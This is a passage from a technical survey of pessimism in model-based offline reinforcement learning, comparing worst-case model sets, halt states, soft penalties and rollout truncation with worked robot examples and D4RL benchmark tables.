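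average over the data of TV(P̂(·|s,a), P(·|s,a))² ≤ ξ,

where TV is the total variation distance and ξ is now a tolerance that shrinks as the data grow. The policy solves

max over policies π of the min over plausible models P of the return of π in P.

Suppose the true environment is in the set. The worst-case return of any policy is then no higher than its real return. Write W(π) for the worst-case return, π̂ for the policy with the highest W, and π* for any competitor. It follows that

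real(π̂) ≥ W(π̂) ≥ W(π*),

so π̂ can trail π* by no more than real(π*) − W(π*), the amount by which the worst case underrates the competitor. That amount is small if the data cover what π* does. Uehara and Sun show that it falls with the square root of the number of recorded steps, so halving it takes four times the data.

The constraint applies only on the data, so elsewhere a plausible model can predict anything that the designer's chosen class of models allows. If the class is very flexible, an unrecorded turning may lead to the worst place in the yard, but in a rigid class, such as linear models, the recorded steps also restrict what can happen at unrecorded turnings. How cautious the policy is outside the data therefore depends heavily on the choice of class.

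CPPO is mainly a theoretical procedure, because searching a class of neural networks for the exact worst case is impractical. RAMBO, the method of *RAMBO-RL* (2022), approximates the search by adversarially changing the learned model's transitions while the policy trains. Turning the constraint into a cost gives the model a loss of the form

misfit to the recorded steps + κ × the policy's return inside the model,

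with κ setting the strength of the attack. Training alternates between improving the policy on rollouts in the current model and adjusting the model to lower this loss. Where data are plentiful, a change that hurts the policy raises the misfit, so the model hardly moves. Where data are absent, the change is nearly free.

Adversarial training needs no uncertainty estimate, which may give it an advantage over penalties and ensemble minima. Where such an estimate would miss the model's error, an adversarial update can still lower the value, as long as the data do not determine the prediction.

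The benchmark results do not show a general advantage. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* reports an average score of 68.0 for RAMBO over the eighteen datasets. In that comparison, RAMBO beat nine other methods on medium-quality HalfCheetah data, with 77.9, but scored 1.6 on expert Walker2d data. Plain imitation reached 108.7 on the expert Walker2d data in An and colleagues' tests. Expert data cover a narrow set of states, which may have left the adversary too much freedom, but unstable training would also explain the low score.

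### When a lower bound is only a larger penalty

Pessimistic value iteration subtracts Γ from the sum of the reward and the next state's value, which is equivalent to subtracting it from the reward before adding the two. If Γ is β times the u of an ordinary soft penalty, the lower bound is the same as that penalty with λ = β, apart from the clipping, and calling β a confidence multiplier does not make the protection any stronger. *Deterministic Uncertainty Propagation for Improved Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) accordingly treats MOPO as a variant of pessimistic value iteration.

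The worst case and the soft penalty are also related. An appendix to *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* sets out the connection, building on work by Zhang and colleagues. In a strict worst case, an imagined adversary may pick any model within a fixed distance of the reference model m*. In soft robustness the adversary may go further but pays a price α per unit of distance. If the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another, the adversary's best choice at a single step has an exact value:

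min over m of { E_m[V(s′)] + α·KL(m‖m*) } = −α log E_m*[exp(−V(s′)/α)].

For a high price α, the right-hand side is approximately

E_m*[V(s′)] − Var_m*[V(s′)]/(2α).

The second form is a soft penalty on the variance of the next state's value, with a coefficient that grows as the penalty on the adversary shrinks.

Suppose the robot stays on a path worth 10 with probability 0.9 and slides into a ditch worth 0 with probability 0.1. The mean and variance of the next value are both 9. At α = 10, the exact soft-robust value is 8.41 and the penalised mean is 8.55. At α = 1, they are 2.30 and 4.50. As α approaches zero, the exact value approaches 0, the value of the ditch, while the penalised mean falls without limit. A mild penalty therefore approximates a mild adversary fairly well, but a very large penalty coefficient can push an action's estimated value below that of its worst possible outcome.

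The variance in the formula also comes only from the reference environment's own randomness. In a deterministic environment it is zero, and the adversary cannot lower the value at any finite penalty. Practical methods instead use the variance across an ensemble, which reflects both randomness and lack of data. The derivation supports subtracting a penalty proportional to a variance in value, but it does not show that ensemble disagreement about the next state is the right quantity to use, or how large λ should be.

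A lower bound differs from a rescaled reward penalty when it carries the uncertainty through the value function. Suppose three models disagree by a metre about where the robot will stop in the open yard, where every stopping point is worth 10. At the edge of the ditch they disagree by only ten centimetres, but the three points are worth 10, 10 and 0. A penalty on disagreement about position is ten times larger in the yard, where the disagreement is harmless. A bound on value subtracts nothing in the yard, while at the ditch the mean of 6.67 minus one standard deviation leaves 0.89. MOBILE follows this idea by sampling possible next states and penalising the resulting uncertainty in the training target. This addresses the mismatch that made even the true model error an imperfect penalty in Yu and colleagues' experiments. But the penalty then depends on the value estimates, so if the value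 function wrongly rates the ditch at 10, there is no penalty there either.

The methods also differ in whether the adversary chooses a model once or at every step. Suppose a route worth 20 before any losses passes two gates. One model predicts a loss of 5 at the first gate only, and the other predicts a loss of 5 at the second gate only. The route is worth 15 in either model, so the worst case over whole models is 15. Taking the minimum at each step subtracts 5 at both gates and gives 10, a result that neither model predicts. Ensemble minima and step-by-step penalties can accumulate losses in this way. CPPO subtracts both losses only if its class contains a model in which both gates are bad.

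### The four options under a minimum

Replacing a soft penalty with a minimum may achieve little, as the delivery robot's ensemble shows. The lowest of its three members' estimates is 9.9 for the sound route A, 18 for the badly overrated route B and 14.8 for the near blind spot C. The robot still picks B, which has the highest minimum, and earns 0. Each minimum happens to lie exactly one standard deviation below the route's mean estimate, so a soft penalty with λ = 1 gives the same result.

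The next columns are for larger ensembles, assuming independent, normally distributed members with the same means and spreads. The last column is for the original three members plus a fourth model that happens to be correct.

| Option | Lowest of 3 | Lowest of 100 | Lowest of 500 | Lowest of 3 plus a correct model | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9.9 | 9.7 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 10 |
| B | 18 | 15.0 | 13.9 | 0 | 0 |
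| C | 14.8 | 14.5 | 14.4 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Choice | B | B | C | A | |

With 500 members, the policy moves from B to C and still earns nothing. C's error is 75 times its u, and no feasible ensemble gives a c close to 75. C's u is so close to zero that multiplying it by 3 instead of 1 makes little difference.

Including one correct model is enough to fix the problem. The choice of models matters more here than the form of the bound, because the mean minus one standard deviation over the same four models also selects A. The correct model's estimates for B and C differ from the others', which widens the spread enough to rule out both.

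Uehara and Sun assume that the true environment belongs to the class of models. This matters in practice because a worst case protects the policy if some plausible model is at least as bad for it as reality. If all the models make the same favourable error, the worst case includes that error too. A set of ten neural networks will never contain the exact true environment, so the realistic hope is that one of them underestimates the return wherever the policy goes.

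### Does a worst case fixate on one model?

A set of models wide enough to include the true one will usually include some that are far too pessimistic. Guo, Shao and Geng (2022), in *Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism-Modulated Dynamics Belief*, object that the worst-case estimate then depends on a single model. Suppose that in one model out of ten the robot earns 4 on either of two roads, and in the other nine it earns 5 on the first road and 12 on the second. The worst-case estimate is 4 for both roads, although the second is never worse and is much better in nine of the ten models.

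They also object to fixing the set before training. A designer might build a set that contains the true model with probability 90%, expecting a guarantee at that level. But the final policy may do better in many of the excluded models than in the worst model inside the set. Adding those models would not change the minimum, so the guarantee may hold with probability 99%, and the policy has given up return for more confidence than the designer wanted.

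Their alternative keeps a belief, a probability distribution over models, and resamples from it. For each imagined step it draws N candidate models, ranks them by the value of the next state they predict, and uses the k-th lowest. The training target is

r(s,a) + γ × the average, over draws of N models, of the k-th lowest expected next value.

With N = k = 1, this is ordinary training on randomly chosen models. Guo and colleagues prove that the procedure amounts to training in a single environment built from a reweighted belief. The weights peak at the models ranked a fraction (k−1)/(N−1) of the way up from the worst, which is one ninth with their default of N = 10 and k = 2. Neighbouring models keep some weight. The value estimate always falls as N grows and rises as k grows.

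Taking the second or third lowest of ten sampled next-state values gives a milder lower bound than taking the minimum. If the values are normally distributed across the belief, the lowest of ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations below the mean, the second lowest 1.00 and the third lowest 0.66. Guo and colleagues tested all three on medium-quality data and recorded the return in both the pessimistic game and the real environment, which here is the physics simulator.

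| k (N = 10) | Hopper, imagined | Hopper, real | Walker2d, imagined | Walker2d, real | HalfCheetah, imagined | HalfCheetah, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.6 | 106.2 | 33.3 | 82.6 | 63.1 | 70.7 |
| 2 | 105.2 | 106.8 | 77.2 | 94.2 | 67.3 | 75.6 |
| 3 | 106.6 | 90.8 | 82.5 | 105.1 | 70.1 | 77.3 |

On Walker2d and HalfCheetah, relaxing the caution raised the real return, and the imagined return stayed below it throughout. On Hopper, raising k from 2 to 3 increased the imagined return slightly but lowered the real return by 16 points, which left the supposed lower bound above the real return. This looks like exploitation, although the real scores at k = 3 varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 17.5. A designer who saw only the imagined returns would have had no reason to stop at k = 2.

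Guo and colleagues also tracked the models' disagreement along the policy's path during training, which fell sharply at first and then rose slowly while the estimated value rose. They conclude that the policy first retreats to familiar states and then moves beyond them, relying on the models to generalise. The real return held up in these runs, so the later movement seems to have been mostly sound. However, a policy that was starting to find a blind spot in the models would show the same pattern.

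With one setting for every task, the method averaged 88.2 on the eighteen datasets, compared with 85.2 for EDAC, which used separate settings for each. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* goes further with PhyB, which draws ten models from a larger pool, keeps the five with the lowest next-state values, and averages them with weights proportional to exp(−q/λ), where q is a model's predicted next-state value. The parameter λ, unrelated to the penalty coefficient, controls how strongly the worst models dominate. PhyB averaged 91.0. A variant that used a single model from the five scored lower on all twelve datasets tested, by 11 points on average, which is good evidence that fixation lowers performance on these tasks.

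The ranking does not hold in one of the same paper's tasks, where the policy must sell a currency holding by a deadline while the exchange rate moves at random. RAMBO's adversarial model scored 99.6 there, close to PhyB's 101.6 and well above both the 85.5 of Guo and colleagues' method and MOPO's 64.7.

Spreading the weight over several bad models answers the objection about fixation, but it cannot give weight to a model that nobody trained. PhyB's guarantee makes the dependence explicit. Its value estimate can exceed the real return by an amount that includes

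2δγ²R·d/(1−γ)³,

where R is the largest reward, δ the probability that the truth is missing from the ensemble, and d the largest distance between the truth and the nearest mixture of the retained models in that case. With R = 1, γ = 0.99, d = 1 and δ = 1%, this term is about 19,600, while no return can exceed 100. The paper calls the condition on δ readily satisfied, given good coverage and a large pool of models. But good coverage is what a policy lacks in the places where it exploits a model, and the bound says nothing useful unless δ × d is below about 0.00005. A further term disappears only if k = 1, when the method falls back to a single worst model.

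A designer can also build a set of models that is certain to be pessimistic enough. The appendix to *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* shows that several methods without a learned model, including BCQ and BEAR, amount to robust training with such a set. Every model in the set agrees with the data on all recorded states and actions. Any unrecorded action leads to an absorbing state, where the reward may be as low as the environment allows, forever. If rewards range from −1 to 1 and γ is 0.99, the worst case for leaving the data is −100. No shared mistake about unrecorded actions can then lead the policy to choose them, but the policy also can't use anything the data do not contain. In a continuous environment, almost every action is strictly unrecorded, so a usable version needs a rule for which actions are familiar enough to allow.

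## Ending the imagined episode in a halt state

MOReL, the method of Kidambi and colleagues, uses such a rule. A detector classifies every pair of state and action as known or unknown. For known pairs, the policy trains on the learned model's predictions without a penalty. The first unknown pair sends the imagined episode to the halt state. Kidambi and colleagues call the result a pessimistic Markov decision process (MDP), where an MDP is a set of states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities.

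### Building the pessimistic process

The construction has four steps.

1. Fit a model P̂ to the recorded data.
2. Build the detector. It labels a pair (s,a) known only if someone can guarantee that the total variation distance between P̂(·|s,a) and the true distribution P(·|s,a) is at most α. Every other pair is unknown.
3. Add a state called HALT. A known pair leads to a next state drawn from P̂, while an unknown pair leads to HALT with certainty, and HALT leads only to itself. The reward is −κ in HALT and the ordinary r(s,a) everywhere else.
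4. Optimise a policy in this process with any planning or learning algorithm, starting if desired from a policy that imitates the recorded actions.

"Unknown" here means that there is no good basis for trusting the model's prediction, though it may still be accurate. Collecting more data nearby or building some physics into the model would enlarge the known region. Older exploration algorithms such as E³ and R-MAX also divided states into known and unknown, but to encourage exploration rather than caution.

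The HALT state has a value of −κ/(1−γ), or −100 if κ is 1 and γ is 0.99. An unknown step is therefore worth r(s,a) − γκ/(1−γ), whatever the model predicts after it. This value includes the reward for the step itself, which is harmless in Kidambi and colleagues' analysis because they assume the reward function is known. With a learned reward model, one absurdly high reward prediction for an unknown step could still lead the policy to take that step, so a designer would also have to cap that reward.

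The halt state exists only during training, and the designer deploys the policy alone. If the real robot skids off the known road, the policy keeps issuing motor commands. It has had no practice at getting back, because every imagined excursion ended at once. To make the robot stop or change course, the designer has to run a detector on it, as Seo and colleagues did with the filter that overrode their robot arm's policy.

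### The detector in practice

Nobody can carry out step 2 literally, because the true distribution is unknown. Even if it were known, every pair in a deterministic simulator would count as unknown, for the same reason that the total variation distance made MOPO's bound useless there.

Kidambi and colleagues use ensemble disagreement instead. They train four networks and compute

disc(s,a) = the largest distance between any two networks' predicted next states.

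A state-action pair is unknown if its disagreement, disc(s,a), exceeds a threshold. The threshold is the mean of disc over all recorded pairs plus β standard deviations. Values of β are tried from 0 upwards in steps of 5, stopping where the threshold would exceed the largest disagreement in the data.

Their working version also replaces the endless halt with a single large negative reward when the rollout stops. The two are nearly equivalent because a final penalty of κ/(1−γ) has the same value as a reward of −κ at every later step. The penalty is the lowest reward in the dataset minus an offset, which is 30 for Walker2d, 50 for Hopper, 100 for Ant and 200 for HalfCheetah. Kidambi and colleagues set these and other parameters using rollouts in the physics simulator, so their tuning, like MOPO's, used information that an offline designer would not have.

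### What Theorem 1 guarantees

Suppose rewards lie between −Rmax and Rmax, and κ = Rmax. For any policy π, write real(π) for its return in the true environment and imagined(π) for its return in the pessimistic process. Kidambi and colleagues prove that

imagined(π) ≤ real(π) + E₀ + E_α

imagined(π) ≥ real(π) − E₀ − E_α − E_T

with three error terms:

- E₀ = 2Rmax/(1−γ) × TV(ρ₀, ρ̂₀)
- E_α = 2γRmax/(1−γ)² × α
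- E_T = 2Rmax/(1−γ) × E[γᵀ]

E₀ accounts for the mismatch between ρ₀, the true distribution of starting states, and ρ̂₀, the distribution estimated from the data. An episode that begins in the wrong state can have an entirely wrong return, so the distance between the two distributions is multiplied by the largest possible difference between two returns. Angelotti, Drougard and Chanel (2020), in *Offline Learning for Planning*, criticise the MOPO analysis for overlooking a similar mismatch. It treats the states in the dataset as the starting states, and the two can differ considerably when the dataset is small.

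E_α covers the errors that the detector misses. If a real and a simulated episode run side by side, they diverge with probability at most α at each known step, so the probability that they have diverged by step t is at most αt. Once they diverge, their rewards differ by at most 2Rmax per step. Multiplying these two bounds and summing over all steps with discounting gives the formula. The square in the denominator makes this the hardest of the three terms to keep small, even when α is fairly small.

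The E_T term accounts for the halt. T is the number of steps the policy takes in the real environment before it first enters the unknown region, so γᵀ is 1 if the first step is unknown and 0 if the policy never enters that region. From the moment of entry, the pessimistic process gives a reward of −Rmax per step, while the real environment gives at most Rmax.

Only the second inequality contains E_T, because −Rmax is the lowest possible reward, so replacing the rest of an episode with the halt can only lower the return. The first inequality protects against exploitation, since no policy's imagined return can exceed its real return by more than E₀ + E_α. The model's errors in the unknown region do not appear in this inequality, however large they are, whereas Yu and colleagues' bound for the soft penalty requires u to cover the error wherever the policy goes.

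Putting the two inequalities together shows how far the learned policy can fall short of the best one, π*. If the optimiser comes within ε of the best imagined return, the shortfall is at most

ε + 2E₀ + 2E_α + E_T(π*).

With plenty of data the first terms shrink, and what remains depends on how soon the best policy would leave the known region.

No offline method can avoid all of that loss. Kidambi and colleagues construct a corridor of states with three actions each, where the right action is almost always missing from the data. Any learned policy has to guess, so the expected time to reach the reward at the far end grows exponentially with the corridor's length. The loss in this example matches their upper bound to within a logarithmic factor.

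All this assumes that the error is below α throughout the known region. Ensemble disagreement doesn't guarantee this, because cases where the models agree on a wrong prediction also count as known.

### The four options under a threshold

The delivery robot has four options: the sound route A (u = 0.1), the badly overrated route B (u = 2), route C in its near blind spot (u = 0.2), and standing still, D (u = 0). Suppose any route whose u exceeds the threshold leads to a halt worth −100.

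| Threshold | Routes that halt | Choice | Predicted return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | none | B | 20 | 0 |
| 0.5 | B | C | 15 | 0 |
| 0.15 | B, C | A | 10 | 10 |
| 0.05 | A, B, C | D | 5 | 5 |

A threshold of 0.15 gives the right route, which no value of λ could do, because any λ high enough to push C below A also pushed A below D. A threshold can separate C from A whenever C has a higher u, no matter how far C's predicted return exceeds A's, and it leaves A's predicted return unchanged.

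For a halt state to work, then, the uncertainty estimate only has to rank errors correctly around the threshold, whereas a soft penalty has to be proportional to the error. If the three models had agreed exactly on C, every threshold that admitted A would have admitted C too, and the robot would have driven into the ditch. The workable range is also narrow, from 0.1 to just under 0.2, and the imagined returns don't show where it lies, because they fall steadily from 20 to 5 as the threshold tightens.

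### How low the halt reward must be

Theorem 1 requires that halting be no better than any continuation. The condition is κ ≥ −r_min, where r_min is the lowest reward the environment can give. If rewards are never negative, κ = 0 is enough, because halting forfeits any remaining reward.

When ordinary rewards are negative, a zero-reward halt gives the policy a reason to seek out unfamiliar states. Suppose the robot receives a reward of −1 for every second until it delivers its load, and the known route takes 20 seconds. With γ = 0.99 and one step per second, that route has a return of −18.2. Driving straight at an unfamiliar gate has a return of only −1 in the model, because the episode then halts at zero. The policy therefore learns to drive to the nearest unknown place, an exploit that the model did not have without the halt. In the real yard the episode does not halt there, and the robot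 may go on receiving −1 per second indefinitely, for a return of −100.

The same thing can happen by accident when someone subtracts a constant from every reward. If episodes never end, this changes all returns equally and doesn't affect which policy is best. But if some episodes can halt, it also changes how halting compares with continuing, so anyone who shifts the rewards has to shift the halt reward too.

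Even when halting is the worst state to be in, a policy may still choose to end up there if it can collect enough beforehand. Thomas, Luo and Ma work out how large the penalty has to be to prevent this in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022). They make unsafe states absorbing, with a reward of −C forever, and assume that an unsafe action leads to such a state within H* steps. At best, the unsafe action earns r_max for H* steps and −C from then on:

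[r_max(1 − γ^H*) − Cγ^H*]/(1−γ).

A safe action earns at least r_min/(1−γ). The safe action is always better if

C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H* − r_max.

At H* = 0 this reduces to C > −r_min, which matches the condition above. The required C grows with the delay because discounting shrinks a distant penalty. For rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, C has to exceed 0.11 if the unsafe state is at most 10 steps away, 1.7 for 100 steps and 55 for 400 steps.

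A designer using a halt state for unknown regions need not set κ that high. The lemma concerns states that are actually unsafe, in a deterministic environment, whereas an unknown region may contain a good shortcut. In a model with random transitions, a huge κ also makes small risks dominate. With κ = 55, the halt state has a value of −5,500, so a 1% chance of drifting into it lowers the expected return by 55, more than half of the highest possible return. Angelotti and colleagues point out more generally that a pessimistic bound with a very large penalty always holds but is of little use, and a policy that maximises it may do no better than chance.

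The designer also has to know r_min, and the lowest recorded reward may not be the lowest possible. A careful driver's logs, for example, contain no crashes. *ROSARL* (2023) proposes a way to avoid choosing the penalty by hand. Its algorithm tracks the lowest and highest rewards and values met so far and uses them to estimate the penalty for unsafe terminal states during learning. However, that method learns by acting, so it can discover a worse reward than any it has seen. With a fixed dataset, the designer has to leave a margin below the lowest recorded reward, such as the offsets of 30 to 200 in MOReL.

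Kidambi and colleagues found that any halt reward of zero or below worked about equally well in their experiments, where robots earn reward mainly for moving forward. They leave open how much the choice of halt reward would matter elsewhere.

### How the threshold changed the results

With the halt, the imagined return tracked the real one closely on all four simulated robots and never substantially exceeded it, as the first inequality predicts. This comparison, which is missing from the unguarded runs, supports the view that the halt reduced exploitation.

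Angelotti and colleagues found that MOReL's policies also scored well above the policies that had collected the data. On Hopper, MOReL reached 2,354 with data from a random policy whose average return was 20, and 3,642 with data from a partially trained policy whose average was 1,376. Imitation alone could not have produced the first result. The datasets were the same size, and the difference between the two scores reflects how much the method still depends on coverage.

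In a later version of the paper, Kidambi and colleagues varied the threshold on Hopper, using a halt reward of zero. The table gives each threshold as a multiple of the largest disagreement in the recorded data, and each return as an average over the last 100 of 1,000 training iterations.

| Threshold | Imagined return | Real return |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,315 | 2,082 |
| 0.2 | 2,480 | 3,244 |
| 0.5 | 3,075 | 3,360 |
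| 1.0 | 3,543 | 3,596 |
| 5.0 | 3,246 | 3,028 |
| No halt | 3,656 | 2,810 |

Up to a threshold of 1.0, the imagined return is a lower bound on the real one, and the gap shrinks from 767 to 52 as the threshold rises. At 5.0 the imagined return exceeds the real one, and without a halt it is 846 too high. The best real return comes at an intermediate threshold, the loosest that MOReL's usual search allows. The real return was 42% below that best at the strictest threshold and 22% below it without a halt. These figures come from one robot, and the table gives no spread between runs.

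Kidambi and colleagues attribute the loss at strict thresholds partly to the optimiser. Ending episodes abruptly makes the imagined rewards and transitions discontinuous, so training becomes slow or noisy. Rollout length is probably another factor. These rollouts last up to 400 steps, and if 1% of sound steps exceeded the threshold independently, about 98% of episodes that should run to full length would halt early. Long rollouts therefore need a threshold that sound steps very rarely exceed.

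They advise loosening the threshold if the policy has trouble improving inside the model, and tightening it if the imagined return is well above the real one. Only the first problem can be seen offline, and someone choosing by imagined returns alone would have removed the halt.

### Does a halt beat a soft penalty?

On twelve D4RL datasets, Kidambi and colleagues report an average of 64.4 for MOReL, which ends the episode, and 36.6 for MOPO, which subtracts a penalty. The soft penalty averaged 65.2 after Lu and colleagues retuned it, so the original gap is not good evidence that ending the episode works better. Averages over the four datasets for each robot show where the scores differ.

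| Robot | MOReL | MOPO | Retuned soft penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 40.3 | 48.3 | 59.9 |
| Hopper | 87.8 | 32.7 | 69.5 |
| Walker2d | 65.1 | 28.8 | 66.1 |
| All twelve datasets | 64.4 | 36.6 | 65.2 |

MOReL's advantage over MOPO came entirely from Hopper and Walker2d. After retuning, MOReL kept its lead only on Hopper, where the datasets differ most. According to Lu and colleagues, the MOReL results use a later release of D4RL whose Hopper recordings have higher returns, while their own results use the earlier, harder release. Much of the remaining lead could therefore come from better data.

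Other differences complicate the comparison. MOReL improves its policy with natural policy gradients on rollouts of up to 500 steps. MOPO uses soft actor-critic on rollouts of one or five steps, or 5 to 47 steps in the retuned version. The retuning took about 200 hours on one graphics processor for each dataset. With a single setting for all datasets, Lu and colleagues' soft penalty averaged 49.0, well below MOReL, but Kidambi and colleagues had tuned MOReL's threshold.

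Lu and colleagues also compared the MOReL paper with its released code. The code has no absorbing HALT state, uses a noticeably different halt penalty, calculates the threshold differently and sets a minimum rollout length of four steps that the paper does not mention. The missing state may not matter, since a final penalty can have the same effect. But these differences make it hard to tell which component produced the scores. Lu and colleagues consider it unclear whether MOReL outperformed MOPO because of its halt or despite it, because it had a better optimiser or model.

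They are right that the comparison can't settle the question, because none of these results changes only the form of pessimism while holding the data, optimiser and rollout length fixed. The retuning does rule out one interpretation of the original scores, that a soft penalty is inherently about 28 points worse.

### A halt outside, a soft penalty inside

A designer can combine a soft penalty with a halt state. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies a soft penalty in a trusted region and ends the episode outside it. Its method, MC-ETM, detects unknown state-action pairs with a trained network rather than by ensemble disagreement. The network gives each combination of state, action and possible next state an energy, which is low if the combination is plausible and high if it is not. To predict the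 next state, the algorithm starts from a guess and moves it, with some random noise, towards lower energy. If the energy is still above a threshold δ at the end, the algorithm has not found a plausible next state and stops the rollout.

For this to work, the energy has to rise steeply just outside the data. Fang and colleagues therefore train the network to distinguish each recorded next state from similar but false ones, which they generate by adding noise to a compressed version of the real state.

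Inside the trusted region, five such models each propose ten next states. Let qᵢ be the average value of the states that model i proposes, counting zero for any whose energy is above δ. The training target is

r − λ × (standard deviation of q₁ to q₅) + γ × (mean of q₁ to q₅).

As in MOBILE, the penalty depends on disagreement about value, not about position.

Fang and colleagues bound the shortfall from the best policy by two terms. The first is twice the discounted sum of the penalties along the best policy's path inside the region. The second is 2Rmax/(1−γ) times the probability that the best policy ever leaves the region. The penalty therefore has to cover the model's error only inside the region, which is a weaker assumption than the soft penalty alone needs. The second term is cruder than its counterpart in Theorem 1 because it gives an exit after 400 steps the same weight as an exit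 at the start.

The paper's halt state has a value of zero, which brings back the problem of negative rewards. In practice, the method also clips negative estimates of the next state's value to zero, so continuing never looks worse than halting. This suits robots that earn reward for moving forward. In a task where every reward is negative, every true value would be negative too, and clipping would erase the differences between good and bad continuations. Negative rewards also leave a gap in the proof. According to one lemma, a policy's value with the halt never exceeds its true value, but the paper allows rewards as low as −Rmax, and cutting off a run of negative rewards raises the return.

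MC-ETM averaged 80.8 on twelve D4RL datasets, about the same as MOBILE's 80.0, although MOBILE has no halt state. The same table lists MOPO at 70.3, almost twice the figure in Kidambi and colleagues' comparison and higher than MOReL's 64.4. Evidently, scores can differ more between published tables than between methods that use a halt and methods that use a penalty.

Fang and colleagues also removed each safeguard in turn, which comes closer to a controlled test. The scores are for medium-quality data.

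| Robot | Both | Penalty only | Halt only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 107.0 | 93.5 | 69.3 |
| Walker2d | 92.7 | 89.5 | 66.0 |
| HalfCheetah | 76.9 | 73.6 | 54.9 |

Removing the halt lowered scores by 7 points on average, and removing the penalty lowered them by 29. Fang and colleagues attribute the larger drop to the policy exploiting model errors inside the region that the detector accepts, where a halt alone doesn't penalise any prediction. However, the test puts the halt at a disadvantage. They don't report retuning the threshold δ after removing the penalty, and a halt on its own would probably need a stricter one. Their rollouts also last only five steps, so a halt can't shorten them by much.

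## Cutting imagined rollouts short

Truncation stops a rollout without assigning it a bad outcome, whereas a halt state assigns one whenever the rollout enters unfamiliar territory. The aim is to stop relying on the model before its errors build up. But the value network then usually has to estimate the value of the missing steps, and its estimate can be much further from the truth than the model's predictions would have been.

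### Fixed horizons and uncertainty cut-offs

The simplest version stops every rollout after k steps. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that MOPO got its best results from rollouts of 0.5% to 1% of the real episode length, or 5 to 10 steps for a 1,000-step episode.

A fixed horizon needs no uncertainty estimate, so it gives some protection even where such an estimate would miss the model's errors. Five steps from a recorded state, the robot usually can't be far from the data. However, the horizon k is the same wherever the robot is. On a well-recorded road the rollout stops long before the model becomes unreliable, while at the edge of the yard the model may be unreliable after the first step.

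An uncertainty cut-off stops the rollout at the step where u passes a threshold. Most methods also cap the number of steps. According to *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, the offline method MOPP sets its threshold at the 85th percentile of u on the recorded data and allows at most 16 steps. TATU, another offline method, sets its threshold at half the largest u on the recorded data and allows at most five steps.

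A truncation rule can also track uncertainty accumulated over the rollout. *Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Anti-Exploration* (Srinivasan and Knottenbelt, 2024) introduces MoMo, which trains a network to assign each state-action pair a certainty between 0 and 1, with values near 1 for pairs similar to the recorded ones. MoMo multiplies these certainties along the rollout and stops when the product falls below 0.95. With a constant certainty of 0.99 per step, the rollout stops at the sixth step, and with 0.999 it stops at the 52nd. A threshold on individual steps would stop a rollout with constant certainty at the first step or never.

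### What the last step is worth

The training target for an imagined step is

r + γ(1 − d)Q(s′,a′),

where a′ is the action the policy would take in the next state s′. The flag d is 1 if the episode has terminated, which removes the future from the target, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a step through an unfamiliar gate earns a reward of 1 and raises u above the threshold. The value network estimates that the state beyond the gate is worth 30, but its true value is 0. The best known route is worth 10. With γ = 0.99, the result depends on how the algorithm treats that step.

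| Treatment | Training target | Does the policy choose the gate? |
|---|---|---|
| Halt with a value of −100 | 1 − 99 = −98 | No |
| Termination with a value of zero | 1 | No |
| Bootstrapping | 1 + 29.7 = 30.7 | Yes |
| No update | None | Only if the network already overrates the step |

MOReL uses the first treatment. MOPO bootstraps at the end of its short rollouts, and MoMo leaves the flagged step out.

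NEUBAY, the algorithm in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, stops a rollout when the robot reaches a real terminal state such as a fall, when the episode reaches its time limit, or when u is too high. Only the terminal state sets d to 1. A programmer can easily treat truncations as terminations by accident, by storing one flag for "the rollout is over" and using it as d. Every truncated rollout then gets a future value of zero, which makes the policy too cautious if rewards are positive and recreates the incentive to drive straight at the nearest unfamiliar gate if they are negative.

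Srinivasan and Knottenbelt's cut still involves bootstrapping, but one step before the action that triggers it. They describe the cut as involving neither bootstrapping nor termination, since the algorithm doesn't update the value of that action. In their pseudocode, the check comes before the model predicts the next state, so the flagged action never enters the training data. But the step before it does, and its target contains the value of the state where the rollout stopped.

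MoMo also guards against an inflated value there by subtracting from the target a penalty that grows as certainty falls, and by discouraging the policy from choosing actions unlike the recorded ones. Removing the penalty lowered MoMo's average score over twelve D4RL datasets from 80.9 to 70.7.

### How untrained values enter the target

Bootstrapping works if training also corrects the later state's value. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that when rollouts are short, training never corrects the values of some states. They call a state edge-of-reach if some policy can reach it at step k of a rollout but none can reach it earlier.

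Suppose all the delivery robot's recorded positions lie within 20 metres of the warehouse. It moves at most one metre per step, and rollouts last five steps.

1. The farthest an imagined robot can get is 25 metres. It can be more than 24 metres out only at the very end of a rollout.
2. The algorithm stores the rollout as five separate steps, each with a state s, an action, a reward and a next state s′. Training adjusts the value estimates at s, using the estimates at s′ as part of the target.
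3. A position 24.5 metres out appears in the data only as s′. Training uses its value but never adjusts it against a reward, so the estimate there is an extrapolation by the network.
4. Some of these extrapolations are too high and others too low. The policy moves towards the ones that are too high, for the same reason that it favours overrated routes.
5. The error then passes back along the rollout. An overestimate of 50 at the end adds 0.99⁵ × 50, or about 47.5, to the estimate five steps earlier.

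More imagined data do not help, because no rollout gets to the edge early enough to try an action there.

So far the error is only as large as the original extrapolation. It can grow because a neural network shares its parameters across states, so raising the estimates just inside the edge tends to raise those at the edge too. Suppose the estimate at the edge is always 5% higher than the estimate one step inside, the step between them earns 1, and the discount factor is 0.99. Each round of training replaces the inner estimate Q with 1 + 0.99 × 1.05 × Q. Starting from 10, it reaches about 1,700 after 100 rounds and ten billion after about 500, although no true value can exceed 100 if each step earns at most 1. The estimates would converge only if the extrapolation added less than about 1%, because discounting would then outweigh it.

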